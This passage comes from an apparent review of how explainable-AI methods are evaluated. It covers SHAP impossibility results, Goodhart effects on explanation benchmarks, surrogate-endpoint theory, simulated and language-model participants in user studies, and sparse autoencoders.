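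Suppose savings is the only feature, and the bank's customers have savings spread evenly between $0 and $9,425, a range that covers exactly three ripples. The ripples cancel out, so the average score is 0.471, the same as under the plain model g(x) = x. The applicant with $1,571 scores 0.157 under both models. A complete method must attribute the whole difference between her score and the average to her savings, so it gives them 0.157 − 0.471 = −0.314 under both models. But an extra $100 lowers her score under the rippled model and raises it under the plain one.

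Any rule for interpreting −0.314 must treat the two models alike. If it returns "more savings would help" with probability p, it is right about the plain model with probability p and about the rippled model with probability 1 − p. These success rates add up to 1, as they would if she tossed a coin. Bilodeau and colleagues use linearity to extend the result to models with many features.

The officer has the same problem when asking whether a feature matters at all. For a customer with average savings of $4,712, the attribution is zero under the rippled model, even though the slope there is again −3. The attribution is also zero under a model that ignores savings and outputs 0.471 for everyone.

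The result doesn't apply to linear models, such as the first loan model, unless the customer is exactly average. For very small changes, the gradient is correct by definition. The theorems don't cover the gradient because it isn't a complete method, but it still fails for the $5,000 question. Querying the model directly also works. Scoring the applicant again with $5,000 more answers her question with one extra evaluation. Questions about many features at once take more evaluations, about 20,000 in an example by Bilodeau and colleagues.

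Defenders of attribution methods reply, with good reason, that the theorems test SHAP on a question it doesn't address. The figure of −0.314 correctly measures how far the applicant's savings put her below the average customer. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of these methods, classifies them by the question each mathematical choice settles. The choice of reference settles "Compared to what?", and the user can choose a better reference. If the reference is the same applicant with $5,000 more in savings, completeness forces the attribution to be f(x) − f(x + 0.5) = −0.61, which is exactly what she loses by not having the money.

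*On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) gives a more general result for Integrated Gradients. Under some smoothness assumptions, moving the reference closer to the ideal comparison case lowers the upper limit on the attribution's error, though the error may not fall. Defenders can also cite Bilodeau and colleagues' concession that extra structure in the data or the training might make attributions more informative in practice than in the worst case.

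This is a better defense of the mathematics than of a bank that prints the same chart for applicants and officers. The bank has to know which question it is answering before it can choose the right reference, and by then it can often get the answer directly from the model. Attributions are still useful when several features change together and someone has to divide the effect among them. Given the failures on standard datasets, a team shouldn't count on its data having helpful structure.

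### Explanations that leave decisions unchanged

Once people can see the model's prediction, an explanation can improve the outcome only by changing their decisions. Suppose officers judge 82 of 100 files correctly with the prediction alone, and an explanation leads them to correct six mistakes and make five new ones. They now judge 83 correctly, so the explanation's incremental utility is one file. If an explanation changes no decisions, as when a customer only wants to know whether to try another bank, none of its properties affect the outcome, however much they helped people guess the model's output on a benchmark.

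The results look the same if the explanation contains something valuable that users can't extract. Suppose an officer has one minute for a list of 40 attributions and needs three seconds for each, so she reads only 20. If the forbidden attribute is 31st, a perfectly faithful list helps her no more than an empty one, although participants with unlimited time would have found it. People can also read everything and misunderstand it, like the doctor who concludes that old age is protective. Haufe and colleagues warn that a method may highlight a suppressor consistently, which would reinforce this kind of mistake.

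We can't tell from a finding of no benefit alone which of these two causes is responsible, and this applies to the fraud-review experiments. Haufe and colleagues cite work by Bansal and colleagues in which people accepted an AI's recommendations whether or not they were correct. The explanations may have held no useful information, or people may have failed to learn from them.

Researchers can separate these causes by replacing the explanation with the conclusion an ideal reader would draw from it, such as "the applicant's sex lowered this score". If decisions improve, the information was valuable but poorly presented. If they don't, researchers can calculate how much better people would have done by acting on the conclusion. If they would have done much better, they ignored or distrusted it. If they would have done no better, the prediction had already given them what they needed.

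### Scores that become targets

A formula can also stop working after researchers have carefully validated it, as *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) describes. Researchers check a score on existing systems, and developers then build new systems mainly to raise that score. The new systems differ from the ones originally checked, so the link between score and quality may not hold for them. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure loses its value once people make it a target.

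A developer could easily do it with the loan model from the discussion of deletion tests, f = 3a + b + 0.1c, by adding a rule that the output is zero whenever any input is exactly at its baseline of zero. Real applicants hardly ever have such a value, so their scores would almost never change. In a deletion test, though, the output would fall to zero as soon as any feature was removed. For the applicant with a = b = c = 1, every possible ranking would get an area of about 0.68, where lower is better. The correct ranking got 1.08 on the original model.

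*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) reports the same kind of result for explanations that highlight words in a text. Simple methods greatly improved scores on the current measures, sometimes to nearly perfect, but no reasonable person would call the resulting highlights more faithful. The paper argues that developers are not to blame, since benchmarks exist to be optimised, and that a benchmark is suitable only if trying to do well on it forces real progress, as happened in image recognition.

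The damage from optimising a score depends on how far the score can differ from the goal. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the score further is useless, from a strong form, in which it makes the true outcome worse. They prove that harm is more likely when the discrepancies have a long tail, meaning that very large gaps between score and goal are not especially rare. A trick like the one above produces a very large gap, and a team that picks the highest-scoring of a hundred methods is likely to pick the one whose trick raises the score most.

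### Telling the causes apart

For each cause, there is a change that should make the benefit reappear, or show that it was never available:

| Cause | What to change | What one would see |
|---|---|---|
| The formula misses the property | Rescore the same explanations with a formula written for the user's question | The new score matches the decisions already recorded |
| The task needs another property | Give the same people the benchmark's question about the same cases | The benchmark's ranking of explanations returns |
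| The prediction is enough | State the explanation's conclusion in plain words | Decisions don't improve, and acting on the conclusion wouldn't have helped |
| Users can't process the explanation | State the explanation's conclusion in plain words | Decisions improve |
| Developers have optimised the score | Test methods that are older than the benchmark alongside newer ones | The score still predicts results for the old methods but not for the new ones |

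Several causes can operate at once, so finding evidence for one doesn't rule out the others. Rescoring is the easiest check because it needs no new participants. But a team that tries twenty formulas on eight explanations will probably find one that fits by chance, so it should choose the new formula before looking at the decisions.

### Why correlation doesn't license substitution

A cancer trial may measure tumour growth because waiting for deaths would take years. Tumour growth is then a surrogate endpoint, a quick measurement used in place of the outcome that matters. A property score is also a surrogate when a team uses it in place of a study with officers.

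The classic standard is Ross Prentice's, from 1989. *Informed decision‐making*, a review of methods for evaluating surrogates, gives his definition: a test for whether the treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test for whether it affects the true endpoint. His main criterion, in simplified form, is

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

where Z is the treatment, S the surrogate and T the true endpoint. Once we know the surrogate, knowing which treatment the patient received must tell us nothing more about the outcome. The surrogate must also predict the outcome, and an effect on the surrogate must bring an effect on the outcome. For explanations, Z is the method, S its faithfulness score and T the officer's success. If officers do better with SHAP than with LIME on cases where the two have equal scores, the score fails the criterion.

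Few surrogates could pass this standard, which *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls very high and probably unrealistic. Passing isn't sufficient either, because something else may influence both the surrogate and the outcome. Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk*, note that this can happen even in a randomised trial, since researchers assign the treatment at random but not the surrogate. With explanations, the difficulty of the case is a likely example. A simple loan file is easy both to explain faithfully and to judge, so faithfulness will correlate with correct decisions even if no officer reads the explanations.

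The consequences can be worse than a missing benefit. Shafie Khorassani and colleagues describe a drug that suppressed irregular heartbeats, which were associated with cardiac death. It won approval on that basis, and later trials found that it significantly increased the risk of cardiac death. This is the surrogate paradox: a treatment improves the surrogate, the surrogate goes with better outcomes, and the treatment makes outcomes worse. They list three ways in which it can arise, and each has a counterpart in explanations:

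- The treatment has a direct effect that outweighs the one through the surrogate. Suppose a new method raises faithfulness enough to add 4 points to officers' accuracy, but its crowded layout costs them 6. They end up 2 points worse off, although among users of either method, more faithful explanations go with better decisions.
- A common cause, such as the difficulty of the case, produces the association between surrogate and outcome.
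- The treatment improves the surrogate for some people and the outcome for others. A method might become more faithful only on files that officers already judged correctly, and more confusing on the rest.

A better test is to estimate the treatment's effects on the surrogate and the outcome in each of many experiments, then examine how the two effects are related. According to Shafie Khorassani and colleagues, the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele judged this the most effective way to assess the risk of the paradox. Even a high correlation between the effects doesn't rule the paradox out. Suppose that across many applications, better-scoring explanations raise accuracy by 1 point on average, with a standard deviation of 2 points, and that the effects on score and accuracy have a correlation of 0.9. If both effects are normally distributed, an explanation with an average improvement in score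 still has about a 13% chance of lowering accuracy. If the average gain in accuracy were 5 points, that chance would be negligible. Using this test for explanations would require many experiments that measure both effects.

### What it takes to carry an effect to new people

Surrogate theory concerns replacing one outcome with another. A benchmark also replaces the people and the setting. *External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) gives conditions under which an effect from an experiment applies to a new population. Researchers first draw a causal diagram that both populations must share. They then mark every variable whose mechanism might differ between the populations. If they leave a variable unmarked, they are claiming that its mechanism is the same in both.

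The effect can be carried over if there is a set of measured characteristics, such as age or expertise, that accounts for all the marked differences. Within each group that these characteristics define, the outcome of the treatment must no longer depend on which population a person comes from. If the treatment doesn't affect the characteristics, researchers can reweight the experiment's results:

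P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) · P\*(z)

Here do(x) means that the experimenter sets the treatment to x, z is a group, and the asterisk marks the new population. Suppose that on a benchmark, switching from a short explanation to a full one raises experienced participants' accuracy by 6 points and lowers novices' accuracy by 2 points. If 20% of participants are experienced, the average effect is −0.4 points. At a bank where 90% of officers are experienced, the formula gives an average effect of +5.2 points. The benchmark's average therefore favours the short explanation, but weighting its group results by the bank's mix of officers shows that the full one is better there.

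The reweighting is valid only if experience itself causes the difference. Pearl and Bareinboim give an example in which researchers record language skill as a stand-in for age. If scores differ in a new city because its people are older, the effect needs correcting, but if they differ because people there learn the language earlier, it doesn't. The recorded data can look identical in both cases, so statistics alone can't distinguish them. A benchmark that records job titles instead of experience has the same problem if an "analyst" is a trainee at one firm and has ten years of practice at another.

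A characteristic that the explanation affects needs a different formula. Whether people read the explanation is probably the most important example. Suppose accuracy is 88% among people who read it and 80% among those who don't. If 90% read it on the benchmark and 20% at work, accuracy falls from 87.2% to 81.6%. The researcher needs the share who would read it at work, P\*(z | do(x)), instead of P\*(z). Even this calculation fails if careful people are both more likely to read the explanation and better at making decisions, because the 8-point gap then partly reflects who the readers are.

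Reweighting usually can't correct for a change of task. If decisions lead to outcomes differently in the benchmark and at the bank, the mark showing a difference falls on the outcome itself, and no description of the users accounts for it. The bank then has to learn the effect from its own data. Pearl and Bareinboim acknowledge that their method relies on background knowledge of where the populations differ. They also describe their conditions as a worst-case analysis and say that stronger assumptions can relax them, such as the assumption that a treatment's effect doesn't vary with certain characteristics.

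Explanation properties add another difficulty because a team can only change them indirectly. It can raise the faithfulness score by listing more features, using a better approximation or switching to another method, and each of these may affect officers differently. Pearl and Bareinboim mention related work on predicting the effect of one version of a treatment from experiments with another. Here the versions are the different ways of raising faithfulness, so a benchmark in which it rose because the lists grew longer is weak evidence about a bank that raises it with a better approximation.

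## How can the properties a task needs be found before deployment?

If a team tests a few explanations on its own staff and SHAP beats LIME, the team still doesn't learn which property made the difference, so it will need another study for its next application. Researchers have proposed three ways to find out what a task requires that take less effort: pooling results from many applications, asking users, and simulating users.

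### A table of tasks and methods

Doshi-Velez and Kim hoped to analyse a table with a row for each real task and a column for each explanation method. Each cell records how well people do the task with the method, for example how much a small decision tree helps doctors identify pneumonia in patients under 30. A technique called matrix factorisation then searches for a few numbers per task and per method that together reproduce the table. Film recommendation services use the same technique to predict what viewers will think of films they haven't seen.

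Here is a small invented table. Each cell gives the gain in accuracy over the prediction alone, in percentage points.

| Task | Full list of attributions | Two largest attributions | Short rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance audit | 12 | 3 | 6 |
| Applicant's next step | 4 | 7 | 6 |
| Nurse's bedside alarm | 0 | 9 | 6 |

Two numbers for each task and two for each method reproduce all nine cells:

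gain = (need for detail × detail) + (need for brevity × brevity)

The audit needs detail and brevity of (3, 0), the applicant (1, 2) and the nurse (0, 3). The methods provide (4, 0), (1, 3) and (2, 2). For showing the applicant the two largest attributions, the formula gives 1 × 1 + 2 × 3 = 7.

The computer finds only the numbers, which a researcher might name "detail" and "brevity". Other numbers fit just as well. If each task's pair is replaced with its sum and difference, and each method's pair with half its sum and half its difference, the tasks become (3, 3), (3, −1) and (3, −3), and the methods become (2, 2), (2, −1) and (2, 0). The applicant's cell is now 3 × 2 + (−1) × (−1), which is still 7, and the other eight cells also stay the same.

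The first new factor adds 6 points to every cell, as if any explanation helped with any task, and the second looks like a single scale from thorough to quick. A researcher using these factors would therefore look for one trade-off, while a researcher using the original factors would look for formulas for two separate properties. More data of the same kind can't show which is right, because statisticians can always "rotate" factors without changing the fit. Requiring the numbers to be non-negative would exclude the new factors but not every alternative.

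Researchers need evidence from outside the table to interpret the factors, such as an experiment that changes only the length of an explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim listed factors as first guesses and expected researchers to alternate between guessing why certain tasks share a factor and testing the guess.

A new application has no row in the table, so its two needs are unknown. A team could estimate them by testing two methods. Suppose that in fraud review the full list raises accuracy by 2 points and the two largest attributions raise it by 5. The needs are then 0.5 and 1.5, and the formula predicts a gain of 4 points for the short rule. But with 500 reviews per condition and accuracy near 80%, each measured gain has a margin of error of about 5 points, so the estimated needs would be very rough. The team could instead predict the needs from a description of the task, such as its time limit,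 but a table with ten rows gives only ten examples from which to learn that relationship.

Filling a table of ten tasks by ten methods with 500 reviews per cell takes 50,000 expert reviews, plus another 5,000 to measure how well people do with the prediction alone. At a minute per review, roughly the fraud analysts' pace, the 50,000 reviews would take more than 800 hours, and medical cases could take much longer. Researchers could leave some cells empty, since a two-factor table of this size has only 36 independent numbers, but errors in the filled cells would then affect the result more.

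*Explanation from Specification* (Naik and Turán, 2020) still described the table as a proposal. In 2024, Nofshin and colleagues (who include Doshi-Velez) complained that user studies usually compare a fixed set of popular methods on one task, so researchers learn little that applies to the next task. Even where studies have filled a cell of the table, their results can conflict. They mention one study of counterfactual simulation in which LIME did best and another in which explanations based on typical examples did better, and nobody knows why the results differ.

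### Expert features and meta-analyses

*The FIX Benchmark* (Jin, Havaldar and colleagues, 2024) looks like part of such a table. It uses six datasets from cosmology, psychology and medicine to measure how well automatic methods group pixels, words or moments in time into units that experts use. For example, surgeons think in terms of organs, and cosmologists think in terms of dense clusters and empty voids. For surgical images, a group's score is the area it shares with the best-matching annotated region, divided by the area that either of them covers. The overall score averages this over all the pixels.

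Jin and colleagues worked with experts to define these units and describe the benchmark as application-grounded. But no surgeon performs a task with the resulting features, so the evaluation is functionally-grounded by Doshi-Velez and Kim's definitions. The difference matters because a useless answer can score well. On images of gallbladder surgery, a single group containing the whole image scored 0.46, while the best real method scored 0.36. That group's score is the share of the image that the largest annotated region fills. On maps of matter in the universe, random groups scored 0.551 and the best method scored 0.559.

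The scores aren't comparable between tasks either, as Jin and colleagues point out, so factorising them would require rescaling each row first. FIX is more useful for choosing the units of an explanation. A surgeon will probably find an explanation made of organs easier to follow than one made of pixels, though someone still has to test whether it improves the surgeon's decisions.

Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, do use human performance. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Whether people saw an explanation had no significant effect on these results,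 and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers focus less on explanations and more on the kind of task and how the work is divided between people and AI.

This is a fair warning to anyone who expects explanations to help in general, but it gives little guidance on which explanations help with which task, because the analysis puts all explanations in one category. If they raise accuracy by 6 points in audits and lower it by 6 points at the bedside, the average effect is zero. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that the effect of an explanation depends on conditions such as the type of AI, but they had too few studies to test this. They also included only experiments that measured the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. The compliance officer's question about whether the model used a forbidden attribute doesn't fit this design, since the loan model alone doesn't answer it.

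In the meta-analysis, how well people and AI did together depended on which was more accurate alone, a task factor missing from Doshi-Velez and Kim's list. When people were more accurate, the combination did better than people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was more accurate, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues cite a study that used the same interface for several tasks. In classifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. A property that helps people find a model's mistakes may therefore be more useful on tasks people do well, such as classifying birds, than on tasks they do poorly,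 such as spotting fake reviews.

### Asking users what they need

Naik and Turán ask users directly for the factors that the table was supposed to reveal. They want designers to first specify the explanation the user needs, and then either build a method that meets the specification or show that none can. Designers usually start instead with a familiar kind of explanation, such as a decision tree.

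This idea of a specification comes from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. In his theory, an explanation answers the question "why this outcome rather than the alternatives?", and the context determines what kind of reason counts as an answer. The rejected applicant and the compliance officer can both ask why the bank rejected the application rather than approving it, but they need different kinds of reason, and a specification that states only the question would miss this difference.

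Naik and Turán expect the approach to work best in forensic, medical and scientific applications, where users already have a rough idea of what an explanation is. Chemists, for instance, have formal languages for describing parts of molecules, and could use one to ask for explanations that identify the parts that led a model to classify a molecule as toxic. The designer can prepare a menu of possible explanations and refine the choice with the user.

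A specification also needs testing, because users can't always state their requirements correctly and designers can misunderstand them. Naik and Turán also discuss a method that translates a probabilistic model's calculations into arguments for and against a conclusion. Experiments suggest that the method's formal rules are not a particularly good match for how people weigh arguments, even though the method seems suitable for a court.

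What users ask for sometimes matches what helps them. In the survey by Liao and colleagues, experts rated completeness much more highly for auditing a model than for supporting a decision, and faithful explanations later did best when participants had to detect a forbidden feature. In other cases it does not. Participants in the meal experiment preferred the explanations that led them to accept more of the AI's mistakes, and participants in the pension experiment were equally satisfied with useful explanations and placebos. According to Nofshin and colleagues, the fraud analysts liked LIME least because its explanations varied least from case to case. This lack of variety is close to robustness, which helped in counterfactual simulation.

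Users can probably describe their circumstances more reliably than the properties an explanation should have. An applicant knows that she can save $5,000 but can't change jobs. An officer knows which attributes the law forbids, and a nurse knows how long she has to act after an alarm. But they have little reason to know whether a smoother or sparser attribution would improve their decisions. Asking them how robust an explanation should be will therefore produce opinions rather than the facts a designer can use in a test, which come from questions about the decision, the deadline and the possible actions.

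### Training a computer to use the explanation

One such test needs no participants. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, train a machine-learning model, which they call an agent, to answer the question that participants would face in a user study. Their method, SimEvals, has three steps:

1. Create many examples of what a participant would see, including the explanation, and label each with the right answer.
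2. Train an agent on some of the examples.
3. Measure the agent's accuracy on the rest, and repeat the process for each kind of explanation.

For the rejected applicant, an example might contain her details, the model's output, a SHAP chart and the question of whether a higher income would raise her score. Each example comes from a different model, because otherwise the agent could memorise how one model treats income and ignore the explanation.

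Chen and colleagues applied this to three tasks: forward simulation, answering a counterfactual question like the applicant's, and detecting errors in a model's training data. They report that when agents did significantly better with one explanation than with another, people did too. They warn against drawing strong conclusions from small differences, or using an agent's accuracy to predict people's accuracy.

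SimEvals measures whether an explanation contains the information that a question requires. If a well-trained agent can't find the answer in an explanation, a person who sees only that explanation probably can't either, so a team can drop it. If the agent succeeds, people may still fail, because the agent doesn't get tired and can combine many numbers exactly. SimEvals also compares whole explanation methods, such as LIME and SHAP, so it doesn't show which property makes one better than another.

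### XAIsim2real: changing the property directly

Nofshin and colleagues designed their simulation, XAIsim2real, to find out which property matters. They don't take explanations from existing methods. They construct each one to have a chosen property and otherwise to be as faithful as possible:

minimise the faithfulness error, subject to the property's loss being zero

The loss measures how far an explanation is from having the property. (For sparsity, which they measure by counting non-zero attributions, a loss of zero would literally require an empty explanation, but their sparse examples keep two numbers out of four.) This gives four kinds of explanation: faithful with no other requirement, sparse, robust, and both sparse and robust. For one of their models, three of these look like this for two different cases:

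| Explanation | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse | (−4, 0, 0, 2) | (0, −1, 0, 0.5) |
| Robust | (−0.85, −0.82, 0.12, 0.74) | the same |
| Sparse and robust | (−1, 0, 0, 0.57) | the same |

The simulated user is a decision tree of depth two, which applies at most two yes-or-no tests. In the forbidden-features task, for example, it might check only whether the forbidden feature's attribution is above some threshold. It learns from ten examples with correct answers, because a person could hardly study more in one session, and its inputs are rounded to one significant figure. Nofshin and colleagues chose such a simple learner to keep their assumptions about human memory and learning visible, though they report that other learners gave similar results.

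Forward simulation requires the user to multiply each input by its attribution and add up the products. One version of the simulated user receives the complete sum. The other has a limited cognitive budget and receives the sum for only the two features with the largest attributions, to represent a person who doesn't have time for the rest.

The simulation combined three tasks (forbidden features, counterfactual simulation and forward simulation), three mathematical functions standing in for the AI, and both versions of the user, for a total of 18 conditions. Nofshin and colleagues chose functions that they knew would make the properties conflict. The first uses only a few features, which differ from case to case. The second combines a steady trend with small ripples, like the savings example with the sine wave, and the third has ripples but no clear trend.

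Faithful explanations did best on forbidden features, most clearly with the ripples-only function. That function's dependence on the forbidden feature was often tiny, with an attribution of about 0.05, and the other explanations tended not to show it. Robust explanations did best on counterfactual simulation with the trend and ripples, because they showed the trend. In forward simulation with the few-feature function, faithful and sparse explanations did equally well when the user had the complete sum. Sparse explanations did best when the budget was limited, because they contained only two features.

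The kind of explanation made a difference in only ten of the 18 conditions. With the trend-and-ripples function, for instance, all four kinds did equally well on the forbidden-features task, because that function always uses every feature and so the answer never changes. The simulation therefore identifies the property a task needs for a particular kind of model, and a team would have to repeat it for a very different one.

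Some of these results are close to being true by definition. An explanation counts as faithful if the sum of inputs times attributions reproduces the model's output. In forward simulation, the user has to predict the model's output, and the simulated user with an unlimited budget receives that sum. Faithful explanations should therefore do well. The simulation is more informative about conflicts between properties, such as how much accuracy a hurried user gains from a sparse explanation, and about whether people behave like the simulated user.

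### The test of XAIsim2real on people

Nofshin and colleagues repeated four of their conditions in their online experiment about imaginary aliens. They recruited 287 people and analysed the 156 who passed the comprehension checks. Each participant saw one kind of explanation, presented as advice from an "alien researcher". Participants studied ten examples with correct answers, wrote down a strategy and then answered 30 questions. In one of the two forward-simulation conditions, the researchers used timers to put participants under pressure and so imitate the limited budget.

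The simulation had predicted 17 differences between pairs of explanations. The table shows how many the researchers confirmed statistically, first among all participants and then among the better-performing half of each group.

| Condition | Predicted | Confirmed, all participants | Confirmed, better half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden features | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Counterfactual simulation, and forward simulation without time pressure | 9 | 4 | 7 |
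| Forward simulation under time pressure | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 17 | 7 | 13 |

Seven confirmations are far more than chance would produce at the researchers' strict threshold for statistical significance. They also found no case where people clearly did better with the explanation the simulation ranked lower. The result for forbidden features is the most convincing, but the idea that hurried people need sparse explanations has no significant support in the full sample.

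The 13 confirmations in the better half are weaker evidence than they seem, because the researchers chose that half by its scores, which were also the outcome they wanted to compare. Suppose that with one explanation five people score 25 and five score 15, while with another all ten score 20. The averages are equal, but the better half with the first explanation is 5 points ahead. The selection also makes chance differences look significant. If scores follow a normal distribution and two explanations are equally good, a test that treats the better halves as random samples will favour a given one about 12% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

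Nofshin and colleagues had a good reason to look at the higher-scoring half of participants. Participants seemed to fall into two groups, those who had worked out how to use the explanation and those who were guessing. In one condition, some scored close to 30 out of 30 and others around 15. A bank may well care most about officers who know how to use an explanation, but the researchers would need to identify such people by something other than their final score, such as the strategy they wrote down beforehand or their answers to separate questions.

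The groups were also small, with 7 to 13 people and a median of ten. If half of a group scores 30 out of 30 and the other half scores 15, the standard deviation is 7.5. With that much variation, a comparison of two groups of ten has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 9 questions. The ten predictions that the full sample didn't confirm may therefore be correct, and the study is stronger evidence for the predictions it confirmed than against those ten.

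The choice of test questions, by contrast, probably made the differences between explanations larger than they would be on ordinary cases. The test favoured cases that the simulated user had answered correctly with the predicted best explanation and wrongly with the others, although it also included some other cases as a safeguard. This is a sensible way to find an effect with few participants.

The strategies that people wrote down show that a simulation can correctly predict which property helps but be wrong about why. In the simulation, robust explanations helped with counterfactual questions because they revealed the general trend. But many of the successful participants who saw robust explanations didn't use them and worked out the pattern from the ten solved examples instead. Nofshin and colleagues suggest that an explanation that never changes is easy to ignore, which left people free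 to study the examples. If this is why robustness helped, it might not help a rejected applicant, who has no solved examples to study.

People also did better than the simulated user on forbidden features. The simulated user, a decision tree, had learned a threshold above zero, while people tended to check whether the attribution was exactly zero, which was the right rule. But four participants checked whether the forbidden feature had the smallest attribution, a mistake the tree didn't make.

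Nofshin and colleagues used a fictional setting so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. They also removed every mention of AI, so that trust in AI would not affect the answers, and chose tasks that people can't do well without an explanation. A bank's loan officer, by contrast, knows a lot about loans, has an opinion of the model and can decide without reading the explanation. The comprehension checks also excluded 46% of recruits, and a bank couldn't exclude that share of its officers. The study therefore shows that predictions can carry over from a simulation to a simplified test with people, but it doesn't test whether they carry over to a real application.

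Nofshin and colleagues presented the work at a workshop of the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning. They last revised the preprint in September 2024, and no larger follow-up seems to have appeared. The method is hard to apply partly because it requires explanations with chosen properties. Nofshin and colleagues could construct these because they had written the functions themselves. When they treated a function as unknown and searched among random attributions, the explanations they found were too similar in faithfulness and robustness to compare.

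### Language models as participants

A large language model can read a written explanation or look at a chart, which a decision tree can't do. *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) gave seven language models the questions from an earlier experiment with people. The experiment compared explanations that named the cause of a prediction with explanations that described what would have changed it. Half of the cases concerned the legal alcohol limit for drivers, which is familiar, and half concerned the safety of unknown chemicals.

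The best models reproduced six of the nine statistical results. They matched people on all the results about predicting the AI's output and did worst on those about confidence. Models that could remember their earlier answers generally came closer to the human results but were less consistent. The researchers acknowledge that the original experiment may have been in the models' training data.

*ConSim* (2025) uses language models in a similar way to compare concept-based explanations, some of which involve hundreds of concepts. It treats the results as an approximation that can justify a later study with people but can't replace one.

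*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026), the broadest comparison so far, adapted five published human studies for 14 language models, including some released in 2026. The studies covered improving a model, learning from one, deciding when to rely on one, acting on advice after a loan rejection, and choosing a film. The paper compared the models' ranking of the options in each study with the human ranking, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. The correlation averaged 0.65 and ranged from 0.31 to 0.88 across models, and newer models were not consistently better.

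An average of 0.65 is encouraging but easy to overrate. Three of the five studies had only three options, so a random ranking would score at least 0.5 half the time. A ranking that scores 0.5 can also put the wrong option first. In the study on reliance, people did best with examples of similar cases, next best without AI and worst with highlighted features. A language model that swapped the first two would still score 0.5, but a team that followed it would give its users no AI at all. The average also leaves out a text version of this study that Kenny and colleagues tried, in which the language models did so well without help that explanations could make little difference.

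The human rankings are uncertain too. In the study on learning, people who saw the three kinds of explanation were right 63.6%, 61.4% and 59.0% of the time, and the analysis treats this order as exact. The language models also did a different task from the people, who had learned to judge blood alcohol levels. The formula for these levels is probably in the models' training data, so Kenny and colleagues gave the models invented data with unnamed features.

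They explain when a language model should rank two explanations correctly. Its accuracy can differ from people's, as long as it errs by a similar amount for both:

|error for A − error for B| < |human result for A − human result for B|

Suppose people are right 80% of the time with explanation A and 70% with B, while the language model is right 90% and 84% of the time. The model's scores exceed people's by 10 points for A and 14 for B. These errors differ by 4 points, which is less than the 10-point difference between people's scores, so the model still ranks A first. If people had scored 80% and 78% and the errors had been the same, the model would have scored 90% and 92% and ranked B first. Running the model more times doesn't help, because that only measures the model's own ranking more precisely.

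Language models are therefore better suited to comparing very different kinds of explanation than to comparing properties. Kenny and colleagues find that the rankings are most reliable where human results differ most. Two SHAP charts that differ only in robustness may change human accuracy by a point or two, and the language model's errors could easily exceed that. Nofshin and colleagues raise the related concern that language models may retain and apply a complex explanation more easily than people do, which would hide the advantage of a sparse one. A researcher who uses a decision tree instead can set the memory limit and see what changes.

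Language models may also represent some users better than others. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compares simulated users with people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria who asked an AI agent to carry out requests, and concludes that the simulated users are unreliable proxies for real ones. Its tasks were conversations rather than decisions based on explanations, so the result may not carry over. Still, a bank whose applicants differ in age, dialect and experience with AI can't assume that one language model accurately represents all of them.

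## Do benchmarks for language-model explanations predict practical use?

Language models can stand in for the people who use explanations, but the models' own behaviour also needs explaining. If the bank uses one to read applicants' letters, the compliance officer will ask whether it responds to signs of an applicant's sex. A feature attribution could highlight the influential words. Much recent research instead tries to identify the concepts a model represents internally, often with a tool called a sparse autoencoder. Researchers compare sparse autoencoders on benchmarks that involve no users, so it is again unclear whether those with high scores produce useful explanations.

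### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a series of layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of numbers called an activation. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, the list has 2,304 numbers. A single number rarely has a clear meaning, because the model spreads each concept over many of them.

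A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Its encoder gives every dictionary entry, or latent, a strength of zero or more. Its decoder multiplies each latent's direction by that strength and adds up the results:

h = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂h + b₂

Here x is the activation, h the list of strengths, and x̂ the reconstruction. ReLU turns negative numbers into zeros. In the standard version, training minimises

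loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ hᵢ

The squared distance penalises a poor reconstruction, while the sum of the strengths, weighted by λ, pushes most of them to zero. This is the same trade-off as between faithfulness and complexity, with reconstruction replacing faithfulness and the number of active latents replacing the number of non-zero attributions. Typically 20 to 200 of the tens of thousands of latents are active at a time. A person or another language model then names each latent by looking at the texts that activate it.

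Suppose an activation has only two numbers, (2, 3), and comes from a French recipe. A latent for French with direction (1, 0) and a latent for cooking with direction (0, 1) reproduce it exactly, with strengths of 2 and 3. So does a single latent for French cooking that points along (2, 3), with a strength of 3.6. The penalty is 5λ for the pair and 3.6λ for the single latent, so training favours the single latent regardless of whether the language model represents French and cooking separately. The model learned its features from unlabelled text, so nobody has a list of the true ones to check against. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, cites a finding that autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points share only about 30% of their features.

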